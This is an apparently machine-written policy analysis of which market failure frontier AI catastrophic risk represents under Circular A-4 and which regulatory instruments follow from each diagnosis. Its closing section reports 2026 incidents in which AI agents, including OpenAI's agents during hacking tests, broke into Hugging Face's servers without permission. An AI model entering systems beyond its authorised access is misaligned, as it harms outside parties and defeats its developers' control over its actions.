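# Which market failure does frontier AI catastrophic risk represent, and which regulatory instruments follow under Circular A-4

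## What Circular A-4 requires an agency to show before it regulates

Circular A-4 is the guidance that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the US president's executive office, gives federal agencies on how to analyse major rules. OMB issued it in 2003, replaced it with a revised text in 2023 and went back to the 2003 text in 2025. Much of it concerns the estimation of benefits and costs, but an agency must also name the problem that its rule is to solve and show why federal action is necessary. This part of the analysis is the statement of need. The usual way to satisfy it is to identify a market failure, a condition in which private decisions in a market do not produce an efficient result. (Economists here call a result efficient when no change could bring the winners more than it costs the losers.)

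The diagnosis matters because different failures call for different remedies. A disclosure rule may be enough when sellers know something that buyers do not, but telling a factory's customers about its smoke may do very little for the neighbours it harms. Four diagnoses come up most often for catastrophic risk from the most advanced AI systems: developers do not pay for the harm they might cause; they know things about their systems that outsiders do not; nobody has enough reason to fund safety research that everyone can use; and developers who race each other take less care than they otherwise would. An agency that wanted to regulate this risk would have to say which of these it relied on and defend the choice.

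Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Because newer models keep replacing them, a regulator would need a measurable threshold, such as the computing power used in training or performance on tests of dangerous capabilities, and would have to keep revising it. Catastrophic risk means the chance of harm so large that no developer could compensate for it. Typical scenarios are a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, a model that enables attacks on power grids, and a system that causes damage on a huge scale outside its operators' control. Fraud and defamation with AI tools can also do serious harm, but a solvent company can usually pay for it.

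Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million a year and halves an annual 1-in-1,000 chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of damage. It would cut the expected loss from $1 billion to $500 million a year, a net benefit of $400 million a year after subtracting its cost. These figures are invented, and there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate the real ones.

### Who writes the analysis and who reviews it

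According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Federal Agency Rulemaking* (2024), an agency's duty to analyse comes mainly from Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton issued in 1993 and remains in effect. OMB (2003) introduced Circular A-4 to agency heads as guidance on the analysis that section 6(a)(3)(C) of the order requires.

The agency that proposes a rule writes the analysis, and the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), an office within OMB, reviews it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Rulemaking Process* explains that, under the order, agencies must send significant rules to OIRA before they become final. The fullest analysis is required for a subset of these, the economically significant rules, which OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026) defines as those with an annual effect on the economy of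 $100 million or more, or with a material adverse effect on areas such as a sector of the economy, competition, or public health or safety. A rule requiring the safeguard in the example would reach the $100 million threshold on compliance costs alone.

An agency normally publishes a preliminary analysis with the proposed rule and a final analysis with the final rule. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, lists the main elements as a statement of need, an assessment of alternatives, a benefit-cost analysis and, in some cases, a cost-effectiveness analysis. The Legal 500's *EPA Sends Revised TSCA Risk Evaluation Procedures Rule To OMB For Review* (2026) reports that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) submitted a final rule on chemical risk evaluations to OIRA on 4 November 2026. OIRA generally has up to 90 days to review a rule, though it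 can take longer, and interested parties may request a meeting with OIRA during the review.

Independent agencies, including the Federal Trade Commission, were largely outside this system until February 2025, when Executive Order 14215 extended it to them (Ballotpedia, *Executive Order*). Moving AI oversight to an independent commission would therefore no longer avoid OIRA review.

OIRA may not hold agencies strictly to these requirements. OMB's reports to Congress suggest that only about half of the major rules that should have a full analysis come with an analysis of both benefits and costs, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis Under the Trump Administration*. Agencies omit benefits more often than costs because they find benefits harder to quantify. Quantifying benefits would be very hard for a risk with no history of losses, so an agency could easily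 end up with a precise estimate of an AI rule's costs and only a vague description of the harm it would prevent.

### Naming the problem

Executive Order 12866 allows an agency three grounds for a rule: the law requires it, the agency needs it to interpret the law, or there is a "compelling public need", such as a material failure of private markets to protect health, safety or the environment. The order also requires each agency to identify the problem it intends to address, including any failure of private markets or public institutions, and to assess how significant the problem is. OMB built the Circular's section on need around these two passages.

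If Congress or a court has ordered the rule, the agency describes its specific authority, how much discretion it has, and which regulatory instruments it might use. If the rule is meant to correct a market failure, the agency describes the failure qualitatively and, where feasible, quantitatively. It must also show that government intervention is likely to do more good than harm.

Showing that a rule has net benefits is separate from showing a market failure. In the safeguard example, the net gain of $400 million a year is strong evidence that the safeguard is worth having, but it does not show whether developers already use it or, if they don't, why not. They might expect other people to bear most of the trillion-dollar loss, not know that the safeguard works, or fear that a rival would skip it and release a model sooner. If they have already installed it, the rule would add paperwork without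 preventing any harm. An agency that cannot answer these questions has not established a market failure, even if its benefit estimate is convincing. An agency can also identify a real market failure but propose a rule that makes matters worse.

OIRA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2011), a question-and-answer document, directs agencies to emphasise net benefits over the ratio of benefits to costs. The safeguard's five-to-one ratio would therefore be a poor reason to prefer it to a more expensive safeguard with larger net benefits.

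Any precautions that developers already take belong in the baseline, which is what would happen without the proposed rule, given existing law and voluntary measures. Hay and Xie (2023) compared the 2003 Circular with the draft revision of April 2023 and found that both direct agencies to consider factors such as how the market is likely to evolve. For frontier AI, the analyst would have to credit developers' voluntary precautions and judge whether they would survive intense competition for customers. A precaution that a company can drop next year deserves less credit in the baseline than one that a contract or a court enforces.

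### Three types of failure, and the other grounds

The 2003 Circular sorts market failures into three types. One is an externality, a cost or benefit that one party's actions impose on another without compensation. OMB's example is factory smoke that harms the health of local residents and soils their property. OMB adds a qualification, which economists associate with Ronald Coase, that the residents and the factory could settle the matter by a deal if bargaining cost nothing and everyone's property rights were clear. An agency can therefore strengthen its case by explaining what prevents a bargain. The obstacle is fairly plain for a possible AI catastrophe, because the potential victims are most of the population and none of them can negotiate with a developer in advance.

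OMB puts two related problems under the same heading. Common property resources, such as fisheries and the broadcast spectrum, can be overused because users ignore the congestion or depletion they cause for others. Public goods, such as national defence and basic scientific research, cannot be supplied to some people without others receiving the same benefit free. Private firms tend to supply too little of them because they cannot charge everyone who benefits.

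Market power is the second type of market failure. Firms exercise it when they hold output below the competitive level to obtain higher prices. OMB cautions that government can also create market power, and that agencies should generally avoid rules that increase it for selected firms. If only the two or three richest AI developers could afford to meet a safety requirement, the agency would need to justify favoring them, regardless of which market failure the requirement was meant to correct.

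The last type of market failure is inadequate or asymmetric information. Information is asymmetric when one party to a decision knows something relevant that the other does not, as when a developer hides a bad test result. It is inadequate when nobody knows enough because producing the knowledge is costly, as with a hazard that no laboratory has yet found a way to measure. Disclosure can correct only the asymmetry, since a developer cannot disclose what it has not found out.

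OMB sets a relatively high bar for rules that address inadequate information or mistakes in processing it. Every market has less than full information, because information costs money to produce and spread, so an agency must do more than show that a gap may exist. Advertising, warranties and independent testers may already give buyers reasonably adequate information. OMB's category of information problems also includes cases where people process good information badly, often when an event is very unlikely and its consequences are very large. The agency must document such mistakes carefully, because their mere possibility does not justify a rule.

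Circular A-4 does not include a race between developers among its three types of market failure. An agency that wanted to rely on such a race would have to describe it in the Circular's terms, probably as an externality that one developer's haste imposes on the others and on the public.

The Circular also lets an agency regulate without a market failure if there is another compelling public need, such as making government work better, correcting distributional unfairness, or protecting privacy and personal freedom. OIRA's question-and-answer document confirms this. An agency could use this ground for AI, but it would have to demonstrate a compelling social purpose and the likelihood of effective action. It would also have to set out the strengths and limitations of the arguments for any intangible values, though it need not quantify them.

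### Why a federal rule

Even after an agency has proven a market failure, the Circular directs it to consider other ways of dealing with the failure before turning to federal regulation. OMB names antitrust enforcement, product liability suits by consumers and administrative compensation schemes. (The Circular's longer list of alternative forms of regulation, such as fees and performance standards, comes later in the analysis.) For AI, the courts are the serious candidate. Liability for damage gives a company a reason to be careful, and an agency would have to explain why that reason is not enough when the damage exceeds anything the company could pay.

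The agency also considers state regulation. OMB sees advantages in it, because local rules can reflect local preferences and states can learn from one another's experiments. OMB suggests that problems that cross state lines, such as acid rain, probably need a federal rule, while local authorities may be better suited to localised problems. A catastrophe from a model that anyone in the country can use clearly belongs in the first group. But the agency would still have to analyse the state alternative, because a state law that binds a developer's whole operation may protect people elsewhere. It would have to ask what a federal rule adds to such a law, and what it costs firms to comply with several different regimes.

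OMB ends the section on need by demanding a particularly strong case for certain kinds of regulation. These are price controls and production quotas in competitive markets, uniform quality standards where voluntary standards or disclosure could deal adequately with the problem, and controls on entry into employment or production. A licence that a company must hold before it trains or sells a frontier model is a control on entry. OMB makes an exception where such a control is indispensable to protect health and safety, and gives the testing of commercial pilots as an example. To use that exception for frontier AI, advocates of licensing would have to show that lighter measures would fail.

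### The 2023 revision and its withdrawal

The 2003 Circular refined OMB's 1996 document on best practices. OMB drafted the Circular with the president's Council of Economic Advisers, and it applied to proposed rules that reached OIRA after the end of 2003. It remained unchanged for nearly twenty years.

OMB published a draft revision in April 2023 and the final version in November. The draft received nearly 4,500 public comments, and researchers judged that 185 of them had unique, substantive content, according to The Regulatory Review. Much of the dispute was about issues other than the need to regulate, mainly the rate at which analysts discount future benefits and the extra weight they may give to effects on poorer people. Xie's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* reports that OMB raised the default social rate of time preference from 1.7 per cent in the draft to 2.0 per cent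 in the final text and kept its recommendations on distributional weighting.

The final 2023 text kept the familiar market failures and gave more prominence to other reasons for regulating, including distributional fairness, civil rights and democratic values, the working of government, and behavioural biases, meaning systematic mistakes in people's decisions. It made these biases a separate reason to regulate, whereas the 2003 text treats them under the heading of information. The final text differed less from the April draft than from the 2003 text. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2023) notes an added emphasis, in the part on developing an analysis, on identifying the need for action as well as evaluating it.

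Some economists thought the revision held agencies to a looser standard than the old text did. Kenkel, commenting on the draft, said it made many useful updates but objected that it departed in important ways from standard benefit-cost analysis, which he describes as a tool for evaluating whether rules fix market failures and improve efficiency. This disagreement affects only part of the case for regulating frontier AI, because both versions count uncompensated harm, unequal information and underfunded research as market failures. The change would matter most to an agency that based its case on people misjudging a remote danger.

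President Trump signed Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (Federal Register, 2025), on 31 January 2025, days after taking office. Section 6(b) directed OMB to revoke the 2023 Circular and reinstate the 2003 version. OMB issued its memorandum on the change, M-25-15, on 12 February, which is why some accounts date the withdrawal to January and others to February. The 2003 version is in force in December 2026. As of July 2026, the White House list of OMB memoranda showed no later memorandum on the Circular.

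The requirement to analyse has also survived. *Reforming regulation* (Leiserson, 2026) treats the White House's cost-benefit requirement as current in October 2026, as does *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* (Leiserson and Bryant, 2026), an essay that TaxProf Blog excerpted in November. The requirement has weakened for deregulation, though. An OMB memorandum of October 2025 cut OIRA's review of deregulatory actions from 90 days to 28, and to 14 for some repeals. *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Shapiro, 2025) argues that formal instructions to ignore benefit-cost analysis in certain circumstances leave a future president who favours regulation with little reason to require it either. A new AI safety rule would add burdens, so it could not use these shortcuts.

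### The deregulation order

Executive Order 14192, which changed the Circular, also requires an agency that proposes a new regulation to identify at least ten existing ones for repeal, unless the law prohibits this. The agency must offset the new costs by eliminating existing costs, to the extent the law permits. For fiscal year 2025, the order set the total incremental cost of all new regulations at "significantly less than zero". For later years, OMB's director gives each agency a cost allowance, which may require a reduction in costs. The order's definition of a regulation includes guidance documents and policy statements, so an agency could not easily avoid these requirements by issuing advice to developers instead.

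The caps apply only to costs. In the safeguard example, the $100 million a year would count against the agency's allowance, and the $500 million of expected harm prevented would not offset it. An agency could identify a market failure, show a large net benefit and meet every other requirement of Circular A-4, yet still lack room under its cap to issue the rule. It could still proceed if a statute required the rule or OMB's director approved an exception. The order also exempts regulations that concern a military, national security, homeland security or foreign affairs function. A rule against AI-assisted weapons development might qualify, but a general safety standard for commercial models would be less likely to.

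### Authority to regulate

Circular A-4 guides an agency's analysis, but the power to regulate must come from a statute. As of late 2026, no federal statute appears to give any agency general authority over catastrophic risk from frontier AI. Existing laws cover parts of the subject. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and the Commerce Department controls certain exports. In a 2023 executive order, President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial capacity for national defence, to require developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety tests. This duty did not extend to installing safeguards, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

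So for now, a diagnosis of the market failure is more useful to Congress than to any agency. A statute requiring an agency to license frontier models would settle much of what the statement of need is meant to establish, leaving the agency to analyse whatever discretion remained. If Congress set a goal and left the means open, the agency would have to work through the whole section on need.

Courts enforce a statute's limits even when the economic case for a rule is strong. The EPA rule that went to OIRA in November 2026 followed a September decision by the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, which rejected the agency's practice of making a single risk judgment for a chemical as a whole. The court read the law to require a separate determination for each use. The same difficulty could arise for a general-purpose AI model, which has far more uses than any chemical. A statute that simply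 told an agency to prevent AI catastrophes would invite a constitutional challenge. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (2025) describes one such lawsuit, in which Texas trade associations argue that Congress gave the federal workplace safety agency so little direction that its power to set standards is unconstitutional.

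## How a diagnosis narrows the choice of instrument

A regulatory instrument is a legal or financial means of changing behaviour. Disclosure rules change what people know, while liability for damage, charges and subsidies change what an action costs, and safety standards and licences change what a company may lawfully do. An instrument that changes the wrong thing can be expensive and still leave the problem unsolved.

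The choice of instrument depends on why a developer has not installed the $100 million safeguard from the example. If the developer expects to bear only a tenth of the $1 trillion loss, the safeguard saves it $50 million a year in expected losses, half the safeguard's cost. Better information about the hazard would not change that result unless customers or investors reacted to it, but making the developer pay for more of the harm could. If the developer doubts that the safeguard works, a credible test could be enough. If it fears losing ground to a rival, a better test would not help, and the safeguard has to be required of both companies.

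### Matching the tool to the defect

Stephen Breyer, a Harvard law professor who later joined the US Supreme Court, argued that regulation often fails because the tool does not match the defect in the market (Breyer 1979, *Analizando el fracaso en la regulación*, the Spanish translation of a *Harvard Law Review* article). He wanted regulators to look for less restrictive alternatives before using the traditional controls on prices, entry and standards.

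Trucking was one of Breyer's examples. The federal Interstate Commerce Commission controlled trucking companies' rates and decided who could enter the business. Such controls can make sense for a natural monopoly such as a local electricity network, where a single company can serve the market most cheaply and customers have no alternative. Trucking had many companies, and a newcomer did not need to build a network. Competition could have held rates down, but the entry controls shielded existing companies from it. Kirkus Reviews, reviewing Breyer's later book, reports his view that the controls merely hindered a competitive industry. Congress removed most of them in 1980.

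In his later book, *Regulation and Its Reform*, Breyer also lists airline regulation, rent control and controls on natural gas prices as mismatches. He treats pollution as only a partial mismatch. Factory smoke is an externality and an emission standard does address it, but he thought government-sold rights to pollute would work better. According to Kirkus Reviews, he objected that emission standards are very costly to administer, discourage voluntary compliance and ignore the difference between firms that can cut pollution cheaply and firms that cannot. So a correct diagnosis can still leave several instruments to choose from, and the choice then depends on how well each would work and what it would cost to run.

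Breyer could judge these programmes by decades of results. Nobody can do that for catastrophic AI risk, so an agency would have to predict a mismatch between instrument and market failure from how the instrument is supposed to work.

### Targets and instruments

Even a well-matched instrument may not be enough if the regulator has several goals. Jan Tinbergen showed in *On the Theory of Economic Policy* (1952) that a government needs at least as many independent instruments as it has independent targets.

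A regulator with two targets generally needs two instruments, just as two equations generally have no solution if there is only one unknown. Suppose a regulator wants developers' precautions to rise by 10 units and shared safety research to rise by 20. Its only instrument is a charge on risky models, and each unit of the charge raises precautions by 2 and research by 1. A charge of 5 meets the target for precautions but raises research by only 5, while a charge of 20 meets the target for research but raises precautions by 40. If the regulator can also pay a research subsidy, and each unit of subsidy adds one unit of research, a charge of 5 and a subsidy of 15 meet both targets.

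Targets are independent when reaching one does not automatically bring about the other. The instruments must also differ, because two charges that affect precautions and research in the same proportions can achieve no more than one. The rule applies to exact targets, and a regulator that only needs to come close to its targets can use fewer instruments.

The number of instruments needed depends on the number of policy targets, not the number of market failures. If developers take too little care both because they do not pay for harm and because they are racing each other, the target in both cases is more care, and one well-enforced standard might achieve it. More research funding is a separate target. A standard could fail to increase it, because a company can comply using existing methods without discovering better ones.

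### The preferences in Circular A-4

The 2003 Circular explicitly ties a type of instrument to a particular market failure in only one case. Where the failure comes from inadequate or asymmetric information, OMB states that informational remedies "will often be preferred". These include mandatory disclosure, government-published information, and a standardised system for testing and rating products. OMB reasons that better information leaves consumers more choice than a mandatory standard or a ban.

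An agency that cannot tell which informational measure is best should consider the least intrusive one that would achieve its goal. A testing and rating system may not need to be compulsory, because companies that score well have a reason to advertise their scores. This could work for AI where buyers care about the result. A hospital may pay more for a model that gives more accurate medical answers, but it has much less reason to pay more for one that is less likely to help a stranger make a pathogen, so developers might gain little from advertising a rating of that risk.

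OMB also directs agencies to count the costs of providing information, including the expense of gathering and communicating it, the useful information it displaces, and the possibility that people ignore or misread it. Mandatory disclosure can also lead firms to overinvest in the characteristic they must disclose. For example, an AI developer might train its model to do well on a published safety test without making it much safer in use.

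The Circular's other preferences apply whatever the diagnosis. OMB generally prefers performance standards to design standards, because a performance standard specifies an outcome and lets firms find the cheapest way to achieve it, while a design standard specifies the means. For a frontier model, a design standard might require a particular filter on users' requests, while a performance standard might require the model to withstand a defined set of attempts to extract dangerous instructions. The agency must weigh the savings from flexibility against the cost of checking compliance. That cost could be high here, because a regulator would have to rely on tests as a substitute for the outcome that matters, a catastrophe that has not happened.

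OMB also wants agencies to explore instruments that work through economic incentives, including fees, penalties, subsidies, tradable permits, changes in liability, and compulsory bonds, insurance or warranties. Changes in liability include policies that alter the incentives of insurers, who may demand precautions from the companies they cover. OMB warns that tradable permits can create "hot spots", places where pollution concentrates because local firms have bought permits instead of reducing their emissions. A similar scheme for AI could allow one developer to buy permits instead of taking precautions, and one careless developer might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

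An agency should also vary the details of a rule, including its stringency, compliance dates, enforcement methods and treatment of small firms. OMB accepts lighter requirements for small firms where their costs or the benefits differ, but considers it inefficient to put a heavier burden on some firms only because they can afford it. An exemption for small AI developers would therefore need to be justified by their models' lower risk or their higher compliance costs, not just by the wealth of their larger rivals.

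### Where the burden of proof is heavier

The Circular requires a particularly strong case for uniform quality standards and controls on entry, both of which AI safety proposals often include. Whether a standard falls under this requirement depends partly on which market failure is diagnosed.

An agency that diagnosed an information failure between a developer and its customers would probably face the heavier burden, because disclosure is the natural remedy. An agency that diagnosed harm to bystanders could reply that warning customers does not protect people who never buy the product. That reply would answer much of the objection, though the agency would still need to show that voluntary standards were inadequate.

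OMB's exception for health and safety applies only to entry controls, not to quality standards. Entry controls also have an exception for managing common property such as fisheries and the airwaves. An agency that wanted to license frontier developers would have to explain why a standard with inspections and penalties could not give the same protection. Its best argument may be that a licence lets the regulator stop a dangerous model before its release, whereas a penalty after a catastrophe comes too late.

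### Four questions for any diagnosis

Four questions connect a proposed diagnosis to an instrument:

1. Whose decision is distorted?
2. How large is the distortion after existing law has had its effect?
3. What evidence would show it?
4. Which instrument acts on the cause?

A diagnosis has to identify whose decision needs correcting. An agency that concludes only that the market underprovides safety still doesn't know whether to regulate the developer that releases a model, the customer who buys it, the investor who funds it or the laboratory that decides against publishing its research. Trucking regulators would have struggled to name anyone whose decision needed correcting through rate controls.

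The size of the distortion depends on the baseline. A developer may already get most of the incentive it needs from lawsuits, state reporting duties, insurers' demands and concern for its reputation.

A shortage of safeguards can have several causes, so an agency needs evidence that tells them apart. If developers neglect harm that falls on others, the agency should see them spend more on precautions that protect their own customers and revenue than on those that protect strangers. If the cause is hidden information, developers' internal test results should differ from what outsiders believe. If research is underfunded because everyone can use it, the agency should see companies fund work they can keep to themselves and neglect work of general value. If the cause is racing, precautions should weaken when a rival is close and recover when it falls behind.

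The last question rules out instruments that act only on a symptom. It can also show that the diagnosis has not influenced an agency's choice, as when the agency would recommend the same licence whatever the cause.

### How well agencies do it

Agencies have a mixed record on this part of the job. Jerry Ellig and Patrick McLaughlin of the Mercatus Center devised a report card to measure it and published one year's results in *The Quality and Use of Regulatory Analysis in 2008* (2012). Nine reviewers read the analyses that accompanied economically significant rules proposed in 2008 and scored each from 0 to 5 on twelve criteria drawn from Executive Order 12866 and Circular A-4, for a maximum of 60 points. The criteria covered how open the analysis was to readers, how good it was, and whether the agency appeared to have used it.

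The average was about 27 points, less than half the maximum, and quality varied widely. Agencies did best on making their analyses accessible and clear. Their biggest weaknesses included the analysis of the systemic problem, the market failure or other underlying cause the rule was meant to correct. Only a minority of the rules had evidence that the agency used its analysis in a significant decision, although such evidence was more likely when the analysis was better.

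The scores rate documents rather than rules, so an agency that explains a sound rule badly can score poorly. They also depend on reviewers' judgments, which others might dispute. The link between the quality of an analysis and its use does not prove that better analysis changed any decision, since an agency that takes analysis seriously is likely both to do it well and to use it. Still, the results suggest that agencies often design rules without establishing what caused the problem, which is a serious weakness when a technology is new and there is little evidence about causes.

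### The American memorandum on AI

The White House has already told agencies how to apply this method to AI. *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Vought, 2020), better known as memorandum M-21-06, gave all federal agencies, including the independent ones, principles for regulating AI outside government. Russell Vought, then OMB's director, issued it on 17 November 2020 under an executive order on American leadership in AI.

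Its appendix on rulemaking calls for much the same statement of need as Circular A-4 and refers agencies to the 2003 text for technical guidance. The appendix's example of a market failure is asymmetric information, and its examples of other needs include preventing unlawful discrimination and advancing national security.

Vought shared the Circular's preference for performance standards and predicted that rigid design rules would usually be impractical because AI changes so quickly. He asked agencies to consider alternatives to regulation, including pilot programmes, voluntary standards and guidance for particular industries. He also warned them against holding AI to "an impossibly high standard" and told them to compare its risks with those of the systems it would replace. That comparison is easy enough for a program that reads medical scans, but harder for a catastrophe that the older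 system could not have caused.

The memorandum bases the choice of instrument mainly on the degree of risk. Agencies can use disclosure or consumer education for lower-risk applications, and should consider measures such as backup systems and ways of controlling an application that fails for higher-risk ones. This is sensible but incomplete, because two equally grave risks can have different causes. If the developer of a high-risk system does not know how to make it safe, the remedy may be research, whereas a developer that knows how but finds it unprofitable needs a stronger incentive.

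The memorandum would in any case have given an agency only limited help with frontier AI, because it focuses on "narrow" AI, which performs specialised tasks. Vought acknowledged that an AI application might pursue its goals in ways people did not intend and cause harm. He listed effects on safety and security among the possible consequences but did not discuss catastrophic harm.

Agencies had until 17 May 2021 to submit plans for following the memorandum. The template covered legal authority, information collected from companies, priority uses of AI, regulatory barriers and planned rules, but it had no heading for market failures or other problems that might call for regulation. The Department of Energy's notice *M-21-06* (2021), published that August, says only that the department had no information to provide in response.

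It is unclear whether agencies still treat M-21-06 as current guidance. In January 2021, President Biden revoked two deregulation orders that it cites, but the 2003 Circular on which its analytical advice depends is back in force. Mondaq's *OMB Directs Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption and Devise Governance Strategy* describes a newer memorandum, M-25-21 of April 2025, which covers agencies' own development, use and purchase of AI. M-21-06 excludes the government's own use of AI, so the newer memorandum does not replace it.

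### The British impact assessment

The British government produced a full analysis, although not under Circular A-4. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023) accompanied a white paper on AI regulation. The assessment diagnosed information asymmetry, misaligned incentives, negative externalities and regulatory failure, and also made a fairness argument about discrimination.

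Several of these resemble the diagnoses offered for frontier AI. The department found information gaps between suppliers and both users and regulators. Under misaligned incentives, it described companies that cut back on testing to gain the advantage of being first to market. The externalities it listed included possible existential harm from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could solve problems in any field requiring human-level intelligence. It said such harm could occur if someone programmed a system to do something devastating, or if a system with a beneficial goal found a destructive way to reach it.

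The department compared three options with doing nothing. Under the first, existing regulators would follow voluntary principles. Under the second, they would have a legal duty to take the principles into account, with support from central government. The third and most demanding option was a new AI regulator with mandatory requirements modelled on the European Union's draft AI Act. The department had already rejected quality ratings for all AI systems because it did not think one rating could be meaningful across so many uses. That is a practical objection to the kind of remedy OMB favours for information failures, but it has less force against a test for one specific danger.

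| Option | Costs (£ million) | Monetised benefits (£ million) | Net value (£ million) | Reduction in AI risks and harms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary principles | 203.4 | 35.9 | −167.6 | Low |
| Duty on existing regulators | 387.0 | 35.9 | −351.1 | Medium |
| New regulator and mandatory rules | 7,566.7 | 56.7 | −7,510.1 | High |

The figures are present values over ten years. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology put a monetary value on only one benefit, additional profit for AI companies, on the theory that regulation would raise public trust and therefore demand. It rated the reduction in harm, a main reason for acting, only as low, medium or high. It marked several important assumptions, including the share of AI businesses that would act under each option, with the words "No evidence to support this estimate".

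The department preferred the duty on existing regulators. All three options had a negative net value, so its choice depended on benefits that it had not priced. In this situation, OMB recommends a break-even calculation, which finds how large the missing benefits would have to be to change the answer. The mandatory option's net value was about £7.2 billion lower than the preferred option's. If a catastrophe would cost £1 trillion, the mandatory option would have to reduce its probability over the decade by about 0.7 percentage points more than the preferred option would to make up the difference. Halving an annual 1-in-1,000 chance would be worth about £5 billion before discounting, which is too little. Halving a 1-in-500 chance would be worth about £10 billion and would reverse the ranking, but no one has data that could distinguish between those two probabilities.

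Even this comparison is biased against regulating frontier AI. The department assumed that the mandatory option would lead about 173,000 businesses that use AI (40 per cent of some 432,000) to take action, in addition to all the AI companies. A rule for a few frontier developers would probably cost much less, but none of the options was such a rule. The preferred option put no new legal duties on AI suppliers. For existential risk, the department recommended building the capacity to regulate, and its plan included central monitoring of risks and emerging technology. Monitoring could help with the government's lack of information, but it would not make a developer pay for the harm it might impose on others.

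The department published the assessment for consultation and planned a fuller one for the final stage. The UK government (2023) took comments on it and the white paper until 21 June. The government's response to the consultation, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, includes an annex summarising the evidence it received on the assessment.

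## Catastrophic harm as a cost developers do not pay

If a frontier model caused a catastrophe, most of the victims would never have dealt with its developer, and the developer could not compensate them. In the Circular's terms, the harm is an externality, like factory smoke. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) uses the same term, saying that innovation needs guardrails so that it does not impose "excessive negative externalities on society". But its three reasons for targeted regulation are that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, that deployed models are hard to keep from misuse, and that models spread quickly. These reasons explain why the harm is difficult to control, but not why a developer would spend too little on controlling it. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung et al., 2024) includes the gap between developers' incentives and the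 public interest among the assumptions behind its advice.

An agency would have to compare what a catastrophe would cost society with what it would cost the developer, rather than assume a gap between the two.

### The developer's calculation

A developer that cares only about money buys a precaution if it costs less than the damages it expects to avoid. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, starts from an ideal case in which everyone is rational and fully informed and the courts work as intended. Each company then takes care up to the point where one more dollar of precaution prevents one dollar of harm. In practice, victims may never manage to sue a company, and it cannot pay out more than it has. A company that could owe more in damages than it can pay is called judgment-proof.

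The two savings can be written as follows:

- Society's saving = cut in annual probability × harm
- Developer's saving = cut in annual probability × chance of having to pay × the smaller of the harm and the developer's reachable assets

The safeguard in the example cuts the annual probability of catastrophe by 0.0005, which saves society $500 million a year. Suppose the courts could reach $50 billion of the developer's assets. Even if victims were certain to win, the safeguard would save the developer at most $25 million a year. It costs $100 million a year, so the developer does not buy it, and society forgoes a net gain of $400 million a year.

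The developer would break even only if its reachable assets, multiplied by the chance of having to pay, came to $200 billion.

| What the developer stands to lose | Chance of losing it after a catastrophe | Annual saving to the developer | Does it buy at $100 million? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $50 billion | 50% | $12.5 million | No |
| $50 billion | 100% | $25 million | No |
| $200 billion | 100% | $100 million | Breaks even |
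| $300 billion | 50% | $75 million | No |
| $300 billion | 100% | $150 million | Yes |
| $1 trillion | 100% | $500 million | Yes |

The limit on assets also distorts a developer's choice of precautions. A different safeguard might leave the probability at 1 in 1,000 but shrink the catastrophe from $1 trillion to $100 billion. This would save society an expected $900 million a year but save the developer nothing, because either catastrophe would take its whole $50 billion. A developer that thinks only about liability therefore has some reason to make a catastrophe less likely but no reason to make it smaller, unless it can bring the damage below what it could pay.

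The chance that a developer will have to pay may be well below 100 per cent. Victims have to prove who caused their loss, which could be hard if an attacker used several models or if many AI systems interacted. Trout thinks courts are unlikely to hold developers liable for various harms from such interactions without significant changes to the law.

### Why the people at risk cannot buy the safeguard

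Coase's argument implies that the people at risk could pay the developer to be careful if bargaining cost nothing. The developer would need $75 million a year in addition to the $25 million it would save in damages. The public would gain $475 million a year, which is the $500 million reduction in harm minus the $25 million in damages it would no longer recover. Divided among roughly 340 million Americans, the payment would be about 22 cents each for protection worth about $1.40.

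Nobody will organise that deal. Finding and billing 340 million people would cost far more than 22 cents a head, and each would be protected whether or not they paid, so most would leave the others to pay. Many of those at risk live abroad, and some are children. The public would also have to make the same deal with every other developer whose model could cause a catastrophe, and a developer that expected to be paid for caution would have a reason to look careless.

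Giving the public the legal right to be free of the risk does not solve the problem, because the developer would then need everyone's consent, and any one person could refuse or demand a very large payment. Governments can avoid this obstacle because they can tax everyone or impose rules on everyone at once, but that does not determine whether they should use liability, a charge or a standard.

### The incidents of 2026

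Several times in 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) reached computer systems their developers had no permission to enter. These incidents are the best available evidence of who bears the cost when a developer's system harms an outsider.

The best-documented victim is Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into its servers during hacking tests that OpenAI was running, and Hugging Face had to clean up afterwards. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power instead of suing, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). He also asked for complete records of what the agents had done. As of 27 July, OpenAI had agreed to neither request, according to Constantin's *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from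 OpenAI* (2026).

In a CNN interview, Delangue said only that the two companies were having good talks. According to the Russian report *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026), he stayed out of court because he thought cooperation mattered more than conflict, and because a company of about 200 people had neither the resources nor the wish for long lawsuits against the largest AI developers. The computing power was meant for building better defences against such attacks, so much of the benefit would have gone to other people.

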